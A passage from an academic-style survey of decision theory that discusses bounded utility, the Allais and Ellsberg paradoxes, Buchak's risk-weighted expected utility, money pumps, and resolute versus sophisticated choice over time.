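The 1,000 in the first formula doesn't correspond to anything in the world, but it affects the agent's choices. Suppose the agent can save some number of lives for certain or take a 60% chance of saving twice as many. It gambles only if the certain number is 405 or less. Replacing the 1,000 with a different number would change this cutoff, and it is hard to see what could make any one number correct.

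This matters less if utility only describes what a person happens to want. Nobody has to justify wanting a second slice of cake half as much as the first, and extra centuries of life might appeal to a person less and less. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even about this, and they find a bound less plausible for other goods. For example, the ten-thousandth person an agent saves gains as much from being alive as the first.

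A lower limit is even harder to defend, because each extra year of suffering seems no less bad than the one before. If an agent treated deaths as the formula treats lives saved, it would prefer a 99.99% chance of any number of deaths to 10,000 certain deaths. But without a lower limit, the agent can be reckless about losses.

Someone could accept that there is a bound but be unsure of it. Beckstead and Thomas show that even slight doubt can be enough to bring recklessness back. Suppose an agent divides its credence between a theory on which utility is bounded and one on which it isn't, and treats this uncertainty like any other. If it also agrees with any ranking that both theories support, its own utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

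u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂

Both weights are positive, so if u₂ is unbounded, so is u. The agent is therefore reckless even if it is 99% sure the bounded theory is right. It could avoid this by following whichever theory seems most likely, but then a small change in the evidence could completely change what it does.

### Refusing to consider some gambles

An agent might keep its unbounded utility and refuse to consider any gamble with an infinite expectation. This would rule out Lin's St Petersburg ticket but wouldn't stop McGee's Dutch book, because each bet in it has a finite expected gain.

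The rule could also leave the agent with nothing to choose from. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a St Petersburg gamble also has infinite expectation. Wilkinson suggests that a rational person perhaps can't give zero probability to the claim that Queen Nefertiti once played such a gamble. If the agent counts value in the distant past, this possibility alone gives every option an infinite expectation.

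The agent could instead consider only finitely many possibilities at a time. One of these must be the best and another the worst, so its utility would in effect be bounded, and the bounds would depend on which possibilities it happened to think of.

An agent could also leave most gambles unranked. Russell discusses Christian Tarsney's theory that one option is better than another only if it stochastically dominates the other. An agent that follows this theory may accept or refuse a reckless gamble, since neither choice is better. But it has given up completeness, and the theory can also leave it without guidance in many ordinary choices.

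### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. This stops McGee's book. Suppose an agent ignores any probability below one in a million. The agent wins McGee's nineteenth bet only if tails first comes up on toss 20, which has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. The agent ignores the possible win but not the possible loss, so it refuses the bet, and the series no longer guarantees a loss.

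However, almost any result has a tiny probability if we describe it in enough detail. An even chance of ten happy years is made up of tiny chances of each way those years could go, and an agent that ignored all of these would find the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest a better version of the rule, which ignores only the extremes. The agent sets aside a very good result if its chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and does the same for very bad results. It considers these extremes only to break ties.

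Under this version, a tiny difference in probability near the threshold can decide what the agent prefers. If the probability of creating 10^80 good lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, the agent would rather create one good life with a probability just above it. The agent would also still take long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, it would give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

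The rule also exposes the agent to a money pump. Suppose a machine draws one of 1,000 numbered balls at random, and the agent has a ticket that pays $1,000 if ball 7 comes out. The agent values money linearly and ignores probabilities below one in a million, so the ticket is worth $1 to it. A trader announces that if ball 7 comes out, the agent may exchange its $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion dollars. The trader will cancel this offer now for 50 cents.

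The agent foresees that it would make the exchange, because a chance of one in 10,000 is above its threshold and the gamble would have an expected value of $100,000. But its overall chance of winning the billion is now only one in ten million, which it treats as zero. Letting the later offer stand therefore seems to turn a $1 ticket into a worthless one, so the agent pays the 50 cents. It could have kept the ticket for free by turning down both offers.

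An agent that maximises expected utility wouldn't pay, because if it would prefer the exchange after seeing ball 7, it also prefers now to have that option. Ignoring tiny probabilities therefore protects an agent from an infinite series of bets but lets a trader exploit it with two offers.

### Infinite utilities

Russell and Isaacs do not object to infinite value as such. The countable sure-thing principle permits infinite utilities, provided every gamble is worth exactly as much as some possible outcome. Lin's ticket does not meet this condition, because it is worth neither a finite nor an infinite amount. Inventing new outcomes wouldn't help, since each would still be worth either more or less than the ticket.

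Suppose someone values heaven above any amount of money, but his utility for money is bounded. He chooses the option with the best chance of heaven and considers money only to break ties. A St Petersburg ticket might be worth exactly $3 to him, as in the earlier example of bounded utility. He satisfies the principle, so he can't fall into Lin's trap.

But he would give up any fortune for the slightest increase in his chance of heaven. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation with this attitude. Infinite value is in fact impossible, and the civilisation is almost certain of this. It could build a utopia, but because it never becomes completely certain, it keeps spending nearly everything on research into infinite value.

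They also argue that anyone who is reckless about finite goods will have this attitude if an infinite good is possible. For any certain finite payoff, there is some huge finite payoff that a reckless agent would rather have a small chance of getting, and the same chance of an infinite payoff is at least as good. An agent with bounded utility can avoid the attitude by giving infinite goods a limited utility too.

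### Does unbounded utility undermine utilitarianism?

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness causes trouble even without averaging utilities by probability. Given some payoff x₀, a reckless agent prefers a 1/2 chance of some larger payoff x₁ to getting x₀ for certain, a 1/4 chance of some x₂ to getting x₁ for certain, a 1/8 chance of some x₃ to getting x₂ for certain, and so on. One gamble over these payoffs gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.

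This gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ with nothing otherwise, so it is better than x₁. By the same reasoning, it is better than x₂, x₃ and every other payoff it could give. But it seems obvious that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. That principle would make this gamble better than itself. To avoid the contradiction, a reckless agent with transitive preferences must reject either this principle or the even more obvious one that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every state.

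In a more vivid variant of the problem, the agent holds this gamble and can exchange it for a coin toss that gives it either a fresh copy of the gamble or nothing. If the payoffs grow fast enough, the agent will prefer the coin toss to whatever its own gamble turns out to pay. If it acts now on the preference it is certain to have later, it will exchange the gamble for a 50% chance of an identical one.

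This is a problem for total utilitarians, who hold that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. If each extra happy life adds the same amount, the sum has no natural limit, and a utilitarian who maximises its expected value is reckless. Utilitarians have also defended their view with general principles, such as the sure-thing principle and the idea that we can ignore people our choices don't affect. Russell argues that these principles conflict with total utilitarianism once we allow infinitely many states and unlimited populations.

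A utilitarian can answer that these principles may hold only when there are finitely many possibilities, since infinite cases cause paradoxes for many theories. This position is consistent, and Russell allows that utilitarianism of this kind remains a live option. But these examples involve infinity only in the number of possible outcomes, each of which is finite, and the usual reasons for the principles don't depend on that number. It seems just as odd for distant strangers to affect our choices when their number has infinitely many possible values as when it has ten.

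The argument therefore weakens one of the main reasons for accepting utilitarianism, but doesn't refute it. Russell notes that theories with bounded utility can keep some of the principles in full generality. With separate bounds for near and far events, an agent can ignore distant strangers even in infinite cases. With a single bound on the total, the agent can't ignore them, but can still treat a happy life as equally valuable wherever it is lived. In both cases the agent keeps the countable sure-thing principle.

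## Is an agent safe from exploitation if it rejects the sure-thing principle?

An agent with bounded utility can keep the sure-thing principle, but many people make choices that break it. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In it, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the number determines what each of four options pays.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
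|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer the certain $1 million to the mixed gamble because they don't want to risk winning nothing. They also prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million, since they will probably win nothing either way and the $5 million prize is much larger.

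The certain million and the mixed gamble pay the same on tickets 12–100, so under the sure-thing principle, people should ignore those tickets when choosing between the two. The same goes for the two long shots. On the other eleven tickets, the certain million pays the same as the 11% chance, and the mixed gamble pays the same as the 10% chance. Anyone who prefers the certain million to the mixed gamble should therefore prefer the 11% chance to the 10% chance.

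No utilities can make both of the popular choices maximise expected utility. Preferring the certain million requires

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0)

and preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires the opposite. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) traces the conflict to the risk of winning nothing. People think it matters more to reduce this risk from 1% to zero than from 90% to 89%, while expected utility theory treats the two reductions as equally valuable.

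Daniel Ellsberg described another common violation. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, even though the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. These people seem to dislike unknown odds, which play no part in Allais's example.

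One could defend expected utility theory by counting regret as part of Allais's outcomes. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing may feel regret, which makes that result worse than an ordinary $0. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects this defence and thinks the Allais choices are reasonable even without regret. Her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) develops a theory that permits them.

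### Risk-weighted expected utility

One way to calculate expected utility is to start with the utility of the worst outcome and then add each possible improvement, weighted by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory changes only the weights. If the outcomes run from x₁, the worst, to xₙ, the best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, the risk-weighted expected utility is

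REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability p does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value, so the agent is risk-averse.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, calls an agent with r(p) = p² Rhoda. Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0 for Rhoda, $1 million has a utility of 1, and $5 million has a utility of 2. She values Allais's options as follows:

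| | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

Rhoda therefore makes both popular choices. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the mixed gamble, which has an expected utility of 1.09. Expected utility theory doesn't permit Ellsberg's choices, because it gives each colour an exact probability. If Rhoda followed the theory, she would prefer betting on red to betting on black only if she thought red more likely, and then she would also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

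Rhoda can rank any two options and always prefers an option that is better in every state. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, note that Savage introduced the sure-thing principle informally, as a dominance condition that motivated two of his axioms. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, credits Buchak with separating it from weaker dominance principles. Rhoda obeys these weaker principles, which don't imply the sure-thing principle.

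Pettigrew argues that Rhoda maximises expected utility after all, if an outcome's utility can depend on the gamble it belongs to. Suppose a gamble's outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Rhoda values the gamble at 4.14. Pettigrew's method replaces the three utilities with 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, which have an expectation of 4.14. Buchak objects that the best outcome now has the lowest utility. And if we subtract 3 from each original utility, Rhoda's preferences stay the same, but the method gives 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which ranks the outcomes differently. So we can't use the new utilities to work out which outcomes she likes more, even though they match her choices.

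### Two bets on a fair coin

Suppose Rhoda values every cent equally, has credence 1/2 that a coin will land heads, and holds no other bets. If she pays c dollars for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads, her worst result is −c, and she has a half chance of doing a dollar better. She values the purchase at

−c + (1/2)² × 1 = 0.25 − c

so she pays at most 25 cents. If she sells such a ticket for s dollars, her worst result is s − 1, and she has a half chance of doing a dollar better. This comes to s − 0.75, so she sells for 75 cents or more. Her prices for tails are the same. If she buys both tickets she pays at most 50 cents and collects a dollar, and if she sells both she collects at least $1.50 and pays out a dollar.

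These prices are the same as those of a cautious agent whose credence in heads ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, although Rhoda's credence is exactly 1/2. As *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points out, people with the same beliefs and utilities can value a gamble differently under Buchak's theory, so we can no longer infer a person's credence from their betting price.

Rhoda is safe from other Dutch books too. Since p² is never greater than p, she never values a bet above its expected gain. So any bet she accepts on its own has an expected gain of at least zero, and no finite collection of such bets can lose money in every state.

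A risk-seeking agent doesn't have this protection. If r(p) = √p, the agent weights a half chance of winning a dollar at √0.5, or about 0.71. If it considers each ticket by itself, it will pay about 71 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and the same for one that pays a dollar on tails. The two tickets cost it about $1.41 and together return exactly one dollar, so it loses about 41 cents.

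But the agent makes this mistake only if it ignores the ticket it already has. Once it has paid 71 cents for the heads ticket, buying the tails ticket would turn a gamble it values at about 71 cents into a certain dollar, so the second ticket is worth only about 29 cents to it. According to Briggs's review, Buchak answers the Dutch book this way, arguing that the theory recommends either bet alone to someone whose position is otherwise certain, but doesn't recommend both together.

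Rejecting the sure-thing principle doesn't expose an agent to an ordinary Dutch book, but the agent must also reject the package principle, which would let it price a set of bets by adding up their separate prices. If it instead values all its bets together, it accepts a new one only when that doesn't lower the value of the whole set. A set that lost money in every state would be worth less than no bets at all, so the agent could never end up with one. This holds for any finite set of bets, provided that the agent learns nothing relevant between them.

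An agent that rejects the sure-thing principle seems to value the same ticket in two ways, which is the fault that Armendt found in the victims of Dutch books. A tails ticket is worth 25 cents to Rhoda if she has no other bets, and 75 cents if she has a heads ticket. Buchak replies that we can evaluate a whole gamble, but not part of it apart from the rest. Rhoda has only one value for each complete set of tickets, so her mind isn't divided in Armendt's sense.

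However, her choices depend on how a seller bundles the bets. Suppose a gamble wins $200 if a coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. She values it at −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, so she refuses it. She also refuses a package of two such gambles, which she values at −$12.50, but she accepts a package of three, which she values at about $9.40. If the seller offers the three one at a time and tosses the coin after each, she refuses them all.

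Some people think it is irrational to refuse favourable gambles like these, since a long series of them is very likely to make money. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, finds that the strongest argument against refusing relies on an assumption that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should doubt. Refusing is also not a dominated strategy, because taking three of the gambles could lose $300.

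### Paying to avoid an offer

Rhoda is less safe when she can learn something between her choices. Suppose she has a guaranteed $1 million, and a trader is about to draw one of Allais's tickets. If the number is from 1 to 11, which has a probability of 0.11, the trader will offer to exchange her million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she can pay the trader to cancel this offer. The table gives the utility of each plan if paying the fee lowers her utility by f units.

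| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the offer | 1 − f | 1 − f | 1 − f |
| Wait and accept the exchange | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Wait and refuse the exchange | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rhoda uses backward induction. If she receives the offer, she will accept it, because she will value the exchange at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and her million at 1. Waiting therefore amounts to taking the mixed gamble, which she values at 0.9901, so she would rather pay any fee below 0.0099 units than wait. (If her utility is linear up to a million dollars, this is $9,900.) But she could have waited, refused the exchange and kept her whole million whatever the number was, so paying is a dominated strategy.

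Her preference reverses because the draw changes the weights. Before the draw, she gives the exchange's added 1% chance of losing the million a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, and its added 10% chance of a better prize a weight of 0.01. Once she knows that the number is 11 or lower, the possible loss has a weight of 1 − (10/11)², or about 0.17, and the possible gain has a weight of about 0.83. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the draw would multiply both weights by the same number, so it could not change which is larger.

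This is an example of what Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump. It works against anyone who prefers one option to another but reverses that preference when there is some chance of getting a third option instead. In Rhoda's case, the third option is another million. The economist Jerry Green argued in 1987 that agents who violate independence can end up making a book against themselves.

Rhoda's pump would not work on everyone with Allais's preferences. Someone could prefer the certain million to the mixed gamble, and the 10% chance to the 11% chance, yet refuse to exchange a million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. They would have no reason to cancel the offer. Gustafsson has another pump for this case, which we can set up with Allais's options.

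Suppose the agent has a gamble on a coin toss that gives it the 11% chance of $1 million on heads and the mixed gamble on tails. A trader announces that after the toss, the agent may pay $20 to swap what it gets for the option it prefers, which is the 10% chance of $5 million on heads and the certain $1 million on tails. Alternatively, the agent can pay $10 before the toss to end the trading.

The agent foresees that it would make either exchange. But these exchanges cancel out, because before the toss its chances are the same with them as without them:

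| | $5 million | $1 million | $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the exchanges | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| With the exchanges | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The agent must therefore choose between losing $10 and losing $20, with the same chances of each prize either way. It pays the $10, although it could have kept its original gamble for free by turning down every offer. Gustafsson needs only a weak dominance principle to reach this result, and points out that Buchak accepts a stronger one.

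Gustafsson adapted this pump from an argument that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Neither Raiffa's cases nor the one in Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (2020) leaves the agent worse off in every state than if it had walked away, so none of these cases is strictly a money pump. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* develops a related argument in the style of a Dutch book, after criticising Peter Hammond's attempt to derive expected utility theory from choices over time.

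Rhoda might try to escape by evaluating her prospects one stage at a time. She could value the coming offer at 1.65, which is what it will be worth to her if she receives it. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, and she would not pay. But she would value the mixed gamble at 0.9901 if it came as a single draw and at about 1.008 if it came in two stages, although her chances of each prize are the same. Ramsey called this kind of dependence on form absurd.

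Evaluating gambles in stages also doesn't stop her from losing money. Suppose she has a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $100, which she values at $25, and someone is about to give her a clue that will raise this chance to 75% or lower it to 25%. After the clue, the ticket will be worth either $56.25 or $6.25 to her. She gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.25, so she values an even chance of these at $6.25 + 0.25 × $50, or $18.75. She would therefore pay up to $6.25 not to hear the clue, although she has no decision to make and could ignore it. Unless she dislikes early news for its own sake, she gets nothing for this payment.

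### Why Rhoda would rather not know

Even without the staged method, Rhoda sometimes pays to avoid information. Suppose she must choose between the certain million and the mixed gamble, and can first learn for free whether the ticket's number is 11 or lower. If she doesn't learn this, she takes the million, which is worth 1. If she does, she will take the gamble when the number is 11 or lower, and both options pay a million when it is higher. Learning therefore gives her the mixed gamble, which is worth 0.9901. She would pay up to 0.0099 units to stay ignorant, the same amount she would pay the trader to cancel his offer.

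Good's theorem shows that an agent that maximises expected utility never has to pay to stay ignorant. Like Rhoda, the maximin agent in the two-urn example paid to do so, but its credences were imprecise. Rhoda's credences are exact, and the information doesn't make any of them vague. She avoids the information because she disagrees now with the choice she would make later.

*Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* goes further, arguing that if the risk aversion that Buchak defends is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the agent cares only about having accurate beliefs. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* applies doubts about Good's theorem to diversity training, which seems to assume that people will take in accurate information about inequalities between social groups.

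Rhoda may also pay to avoid a coin toss between two things she likes equally. She is indifferent between $25 and a half chance of $100. If a coin toss decides which she gets, she has a quarter chance of $100, a half chance of $25 and a quarter chance of nothing. She values this at 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75, or $18.75. She would pay $6 to prevent the toss, even though she knows that either result would leave her with something she values at $25. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory forbids some reasonable preferences, but they reject her theory and defend a rival account.

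### Is the better plan available?

Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that Buchak's theory can lead agents to adopt dominated strategies. In the main example, Rhoda must again choose between the certain million and the mixed gamble, but now she gets a small bonus, say 0.001 units of utility, if she first agrees to learn whether the ticket's number is 11 or lower.

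If she accepted the information, she would then take the gamble, so accepting it is worth 0.9911 to her, including the bonus. She therefore declines the information and takes her million, which is worth 1. But if she had accepted the information and still taken the million, she would have had 1.001 in every state.

An agent that doesn't look ahead goes wrong in a different way. In an example from Briggs's lecture slides *Risk* (2014), the agent can choose the certain million or the mixed gamble with the small bonus. It chooses the million and means to keep it, but switches to the gamble if it learns that the ticket's number is 11 or lower. Its choices amount to taking the mixed gamble without the bonus, which is worse in every state than the gamble with the bonus that it turned down. Buchak agrees that such an agent is irrational, and recommends that Rhoda either look ahead or commit to a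 plan.

Buchak also agrees that it is irrational to follow a plan when another available plan does better in every state. But she denies that the better plan is available to Rhoda if Rhoda looks ahead. Whichever baseball seats one wants, buying the tickets with a dollar-off coupon is better than paying full price, but someone without a coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price. Likewise, Rhoda can decide now to accept the information, but she can't decide now what she will do after receiving it.

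Briggs answers that a plan can be available even if the agent can never choose all of it at once. Rhoda can take each step when its time comes, so she can have the million and the bonus.

Buchak replies that this depends on what an agent is. On one view, a person is a series of selves who each make their own choices. Rhoda can influence her later self as she can influence other people, by setting up rewards or removing options, but she can't choose for her. On this view, she should predict her later choices instead of assuming that she will carry out her plan, but only her present options are available to her. On another view, the agent is the whole person over time. Whole plans are then available, and Rhoda has no reason to treat her later choices as fixed, so she can resolve to take the bonus and keep the million. Briggs's argument requires both the foresight of the first view and the wider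 range of options of the second, and Buchak sees no reason to combine them.

To support this reply, Buchak imagines that the two choices belong to different people with Rhoda's preferences. One decides whether to accept the information, and the other chooses after receiving it. Both prefer the million with the bonus to the million alone, but they end up without the bonus because neither controls the other's choice. Most theorists wouldn't call either person irrational, since each does the best they can given what the other does. If Rhoda's earlier and later selves are like separate people, the same verdict applies to them.

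Buchak's comparison with the coupon is less convincing. The shopper has no coupon because nobody has provided one, whereas only Rhoda's own preferences keep her from the better plan. One can therefore criticise those preferences without criticising her choice, as Gustafsson did with the academic's circular preferences. Buchak answers that preferences can be rational even if they require foresight or commitment to avoid trouble. But foresight doesn't keep Rhoda out of trouble, because it leads her to turn down the bonus.

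Buchak concedes that her theory must be rejected by anyone who thinks both that rational agents should look ahead in this way and that an agent who ends up with a dominated plan over time is irrational. A defender must either accept that Rhoda can end up with such a plan without being irrational, or have her commit to plans. Buchak suggests that commitment may be the better choice for people who think a person's selves at different times are unified in a way that separate people are not.

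### Breaking a decision into parts

Briggs also argues that Rhoda loses a useful method for making decisions. People usually simplify a choice by grouping possibilities and giving each group a single value. An agent that maximises expected utility can always do this, because the value of a group depends only on what might happen within it.

Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed, may come with a free topping, and may have an unpleasant additive in the topping. Not buying it has a utility of zero, and buying it has these utilities:

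| | Topping with additive | Topping without additive | No topping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | −50 | −30 | −45 |
| Not cursed | 10 | 30 | 15 |

Suppose that all six cases are equally likely. Rhoda gives the worst case a weight of 11/36, the next worst 9/36, and so on down to 1/36 for the best. The four cases with a topping therefore contribute

(−50 × 11 − 30 × 7 + 10 × 5 + 30 × 1) / 36 ≈ −18.9

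Now suppose she learns that a cursed yogurt with no topping would be less bad than she thought, with a utility of −20 instead of −45. The case with a utility of −30 becomes the second worst, so its weight rises from 7/36 to 9/36. The contribution of the cases with a topping falls to about −20.6, although their utilities and probabilities haven't changed. So she can't work out what a free topping is worth to her without considering what happens if she doesn't get one.

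Buchak replies that Rhoda can still simplify the decision by separating the cursed cases from the others. Every cursed case is worse than every uncursed one, and as long as that remains true, changes within one group don't affect the weights in the other. In general, Rhoda can treat a group separately if it includes every case that ranks between its worst and its best. Buchak suggests that this matches how people think, since the curse matters far more than the topping.

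But this method has limits, which Buchak acknowledges. Rhoda can't divide the value of a group into a probability and a utility, and if she uses more than two groups, the value of one can depend on how likely the others are. Decisions about insurance or investments rarely divide as neatly as the curse does. A house fire may happen in a year when Rhoda's shares do well or in one when they do badly, so to price her insurance she would have to consider her shares too. Even her 25-cent price for a coin ticket is correct only if the rest of her wealth is certain.

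Pettigrew identifies a further drawback, which doesn't involve choices over time. Suppose a bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 units of utility if they win and nothing if they lose. An agent that maximises expected utility values each at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. One bet will be worth 100 and the other nothing. If we square each error and add the results, the first agent's total is 5,000 (2,500 + 2,500) and Rhoda's is 6,250 (5,625 + 625). Her estimates are therefore further from the truth whichever way the coin lands.

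Buchak answers that decision theory should tell people how to rank options rather than how to predict how good they will turn out to be. Rhoda also has a reason to reject this way of measuring errors, because she cares more about being right when things go badly. But Buchak accepts that we can no longer think of Rhoda as trying to estimate accurately how good her options are, at least if accuracy matters equally whether the results are good or bad.

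### Giving the worst outcome infinite weight

A more extreme aversion to risk removes some of Rhoda's trouble. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) lets the weights run over any interval, not just from 0 to 1. If the interval is finite, this makes no difference, because rescaling all the weights doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. But if the interval is infinite, the worst outcome can have infinite weight. The agent then prefers whichever option has the better worst outcome, and considers the other outcomes only if the worst ones are equally bad.

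Unlike the simple maximin rule for outcomes, Easwaran's rule respects stochastic dominance. Suppose an agent can choose between a 90% chance and an 80% chance of the same prize, and gets nothing if it doesn't win. Under the simple rule the agent is indifferent, but under Easwaran's it must take the 90% chance. Easwaran's rule also satisfies all but two of the axioms from which Buchak derives her theory.

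An agent in Rhoda's position that gave infinite weight to the worst outcome would keep its million if the trader offered the exchange, because the exchange could leave it with nothing. It would therefore have no reason to pay the trader to cancel. But for the same reason, it would turn down a 99.9999% chance of $5 million.

The reversals also return when the worst outcome is the same for both options. One of Easwaran's functions is R(p) = −log(1 − p). An agent that uses it prefers a 6% chance of a prize with utility 2 to a 9% chance of a prize with utility 1, but prefers a 90% chance of the smaller prize to a 60% chance of the larger one. In each gamble, the agent gets nothing if it doesn't win the prize.

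Suppose this agent has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a ticket with a 60% chance of the larger prize. If it receives the ticket, a trader will offer to exchange the ticket for a 90% chance of the smaller prize. The agent foresees that it would accept, and wants to prevent the exchange. It won't pay a fee that is due whatever happens, since that would make its worst outcome worse. But it would agree to give up more than a fifth of the larger prize if it wins, in return for having the exchange blocked, although it could keep the whole prize by refusing the trader's offer.

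## Does sticking to a plan protect an agent from exploitation?

Rhoda, who gives heavy weight to her worst possible outcomes, pays a trader to cancel an offer she could simply refuse, because she predicts that she won't refuse it. She would save the fee if she could decide now to refuse the offer and then stick to that decision. The academic with circular preferences could likewise keep her contract for free by planning to turn down every exchange and then doing so. Critics doubt that it can be rational to stick to such a plan when the time comes.

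### Four ways of choosing over time

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes an urn that Raiffa used to test preferences like Rhoda's. It holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Suppose Rhoda has a ticket that pays $1 million if a ball drawn at random is orange. If the ball is white, she has a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise gets nothing. The ticket is Allais's mixed gamble in two stages.

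A trader announces two offers. Before the draw, Rhoda may pay $1,000 to replace the gamble on white with a certain $1 million. If she does this and the ball is white, she may then pay another $1,000 to get the gamble back. She values the prizes as before, and each payment lowers her utility by 0.001.

Before the draw, Rhoda values her ticket at 0.9901 and a certain million minus the fee at 0.999. After a white ball, she values the gamble at about 1.65 and the million at 1. She therefore wants to swap the ticket for the million before the draw and swap back if the ball is white. What she does depends on how she chooses over time.

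A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. If Rhoda is myopic, she pays before the draw and pays again if the ball is white. She ends up with her original prizes, minus $1,000 if the ball was orange or $2,000 if it was white.

A naive agent compares whole plans and starts on the one it likes best, without considering whether it will follow through. If Rhoda is naive, she plans to pay once and keep the certain million. After a white ball she compares her options again, changes her mind and pays a second time, so she loses as much as if she were myopic. In other cases naive and myopic agents choose differently. A naive shopper might pay $5 for a coupon that takes $20 off a coat tomorrow, whereas a myopic shopper would turn it down because they would consider only the $5.

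A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. If Rhoda is sophisticated, she foresees that she would undo the change after a white ball, so she refuses the first offer and keeps her ticket. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out. If Rhoda is resolute, she pays once, refuses the second offer, and has $999,000 whichever ball comes out.

| | Before the draw | After a white ball | Value of the result to Rhoda before the draw |
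|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic or naive | Pays $1,000 | Pays another $1,000 | 0.9891 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses | Receives no offer | 0.9901 |
| Resolute | Pays $1,000 | Refuses | 0.999 |

Foresight saves Rhoda from a certain loss in this case, but it can also cause one. Only a sophisticated Rhoda pays the trader to cancel an offer. In the Upfront Money Pump, the sophisticated academic pays $20 for a contract she already has, while a myopic academic would refuse to pay, refuse B because she prefers A, and then take C.

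### McClennen's argument from results

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book, arguing that agents who can carry out their plans do better by their own standards. Before the draw, a sophisticated Rhoda prefers a guaranteed $999,000 to her ticket. She keeps the ticket only because she doesn't trust herself to refuse the second offer, and she would pay a lawyer up to $8,900 to block that offer. A resolute Rhoda gets the same result without paying a lawyer.

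One reply is that people can't always keep their resolutions. In an example that Lotito takes from Hammond, someone is considering an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and would rather never start than become an addict. But anyone who starts will come to prefer continuing. A myopic person becomes an addict, and a sophisticated person never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops, which is a dangerous plan for anyone who overestimates their willpower.

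Rhoda's difficulty is different, because she has no craving to resist after the draw. She could easily refuse the gamble, but she seems to have no reason to. McClennen's argument shows that an agent benefits from being disposed to carry out its plans. It doesn't follow that it is rational to carry out a plan when abandoning it would be better by the agent's current preferences.

### Can a past risk still matter?

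Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, offers Rhoda a reason to refuse. When she values the gamble at 1.65, she ignores the 89 orange balls because none of them was drawn. As Lotito explains, Machina thinks the risk she ran has been "consumed" but is still relevant. He would keep the 89% chance of a million in her calculation even after the draw. She would then still compare a value of 0.999 for refusing with 0.9891 for accepting, so she would refuse. She wouldn't be acting against her preferences, because she would still prefer the million after the draw.

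Machina challenges decision-tree separability, the principle that only what can still happen matters to a choice. Rhoda violates independence because the prize for an orange ball affects how she ranks the prizes for a white one. Under separability, she should ignore the orange prize once she can no longer win it. A money pump that relies on separability therefore assumes that what happens on one branch shouldn't affect choices on another. People who reject independence deny something close to this.

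But the two claims aren't quite the same. Before the draw, Rhoda can still make sure of a million, and she may value that certainty. After a white ball, her ticket's 89% chance of a million is gone, and it is less obvious why that chance should still matter. One could consistently care about other branches only while they remain possible. So Machina shows that separability needs a defence, but not that it is false.

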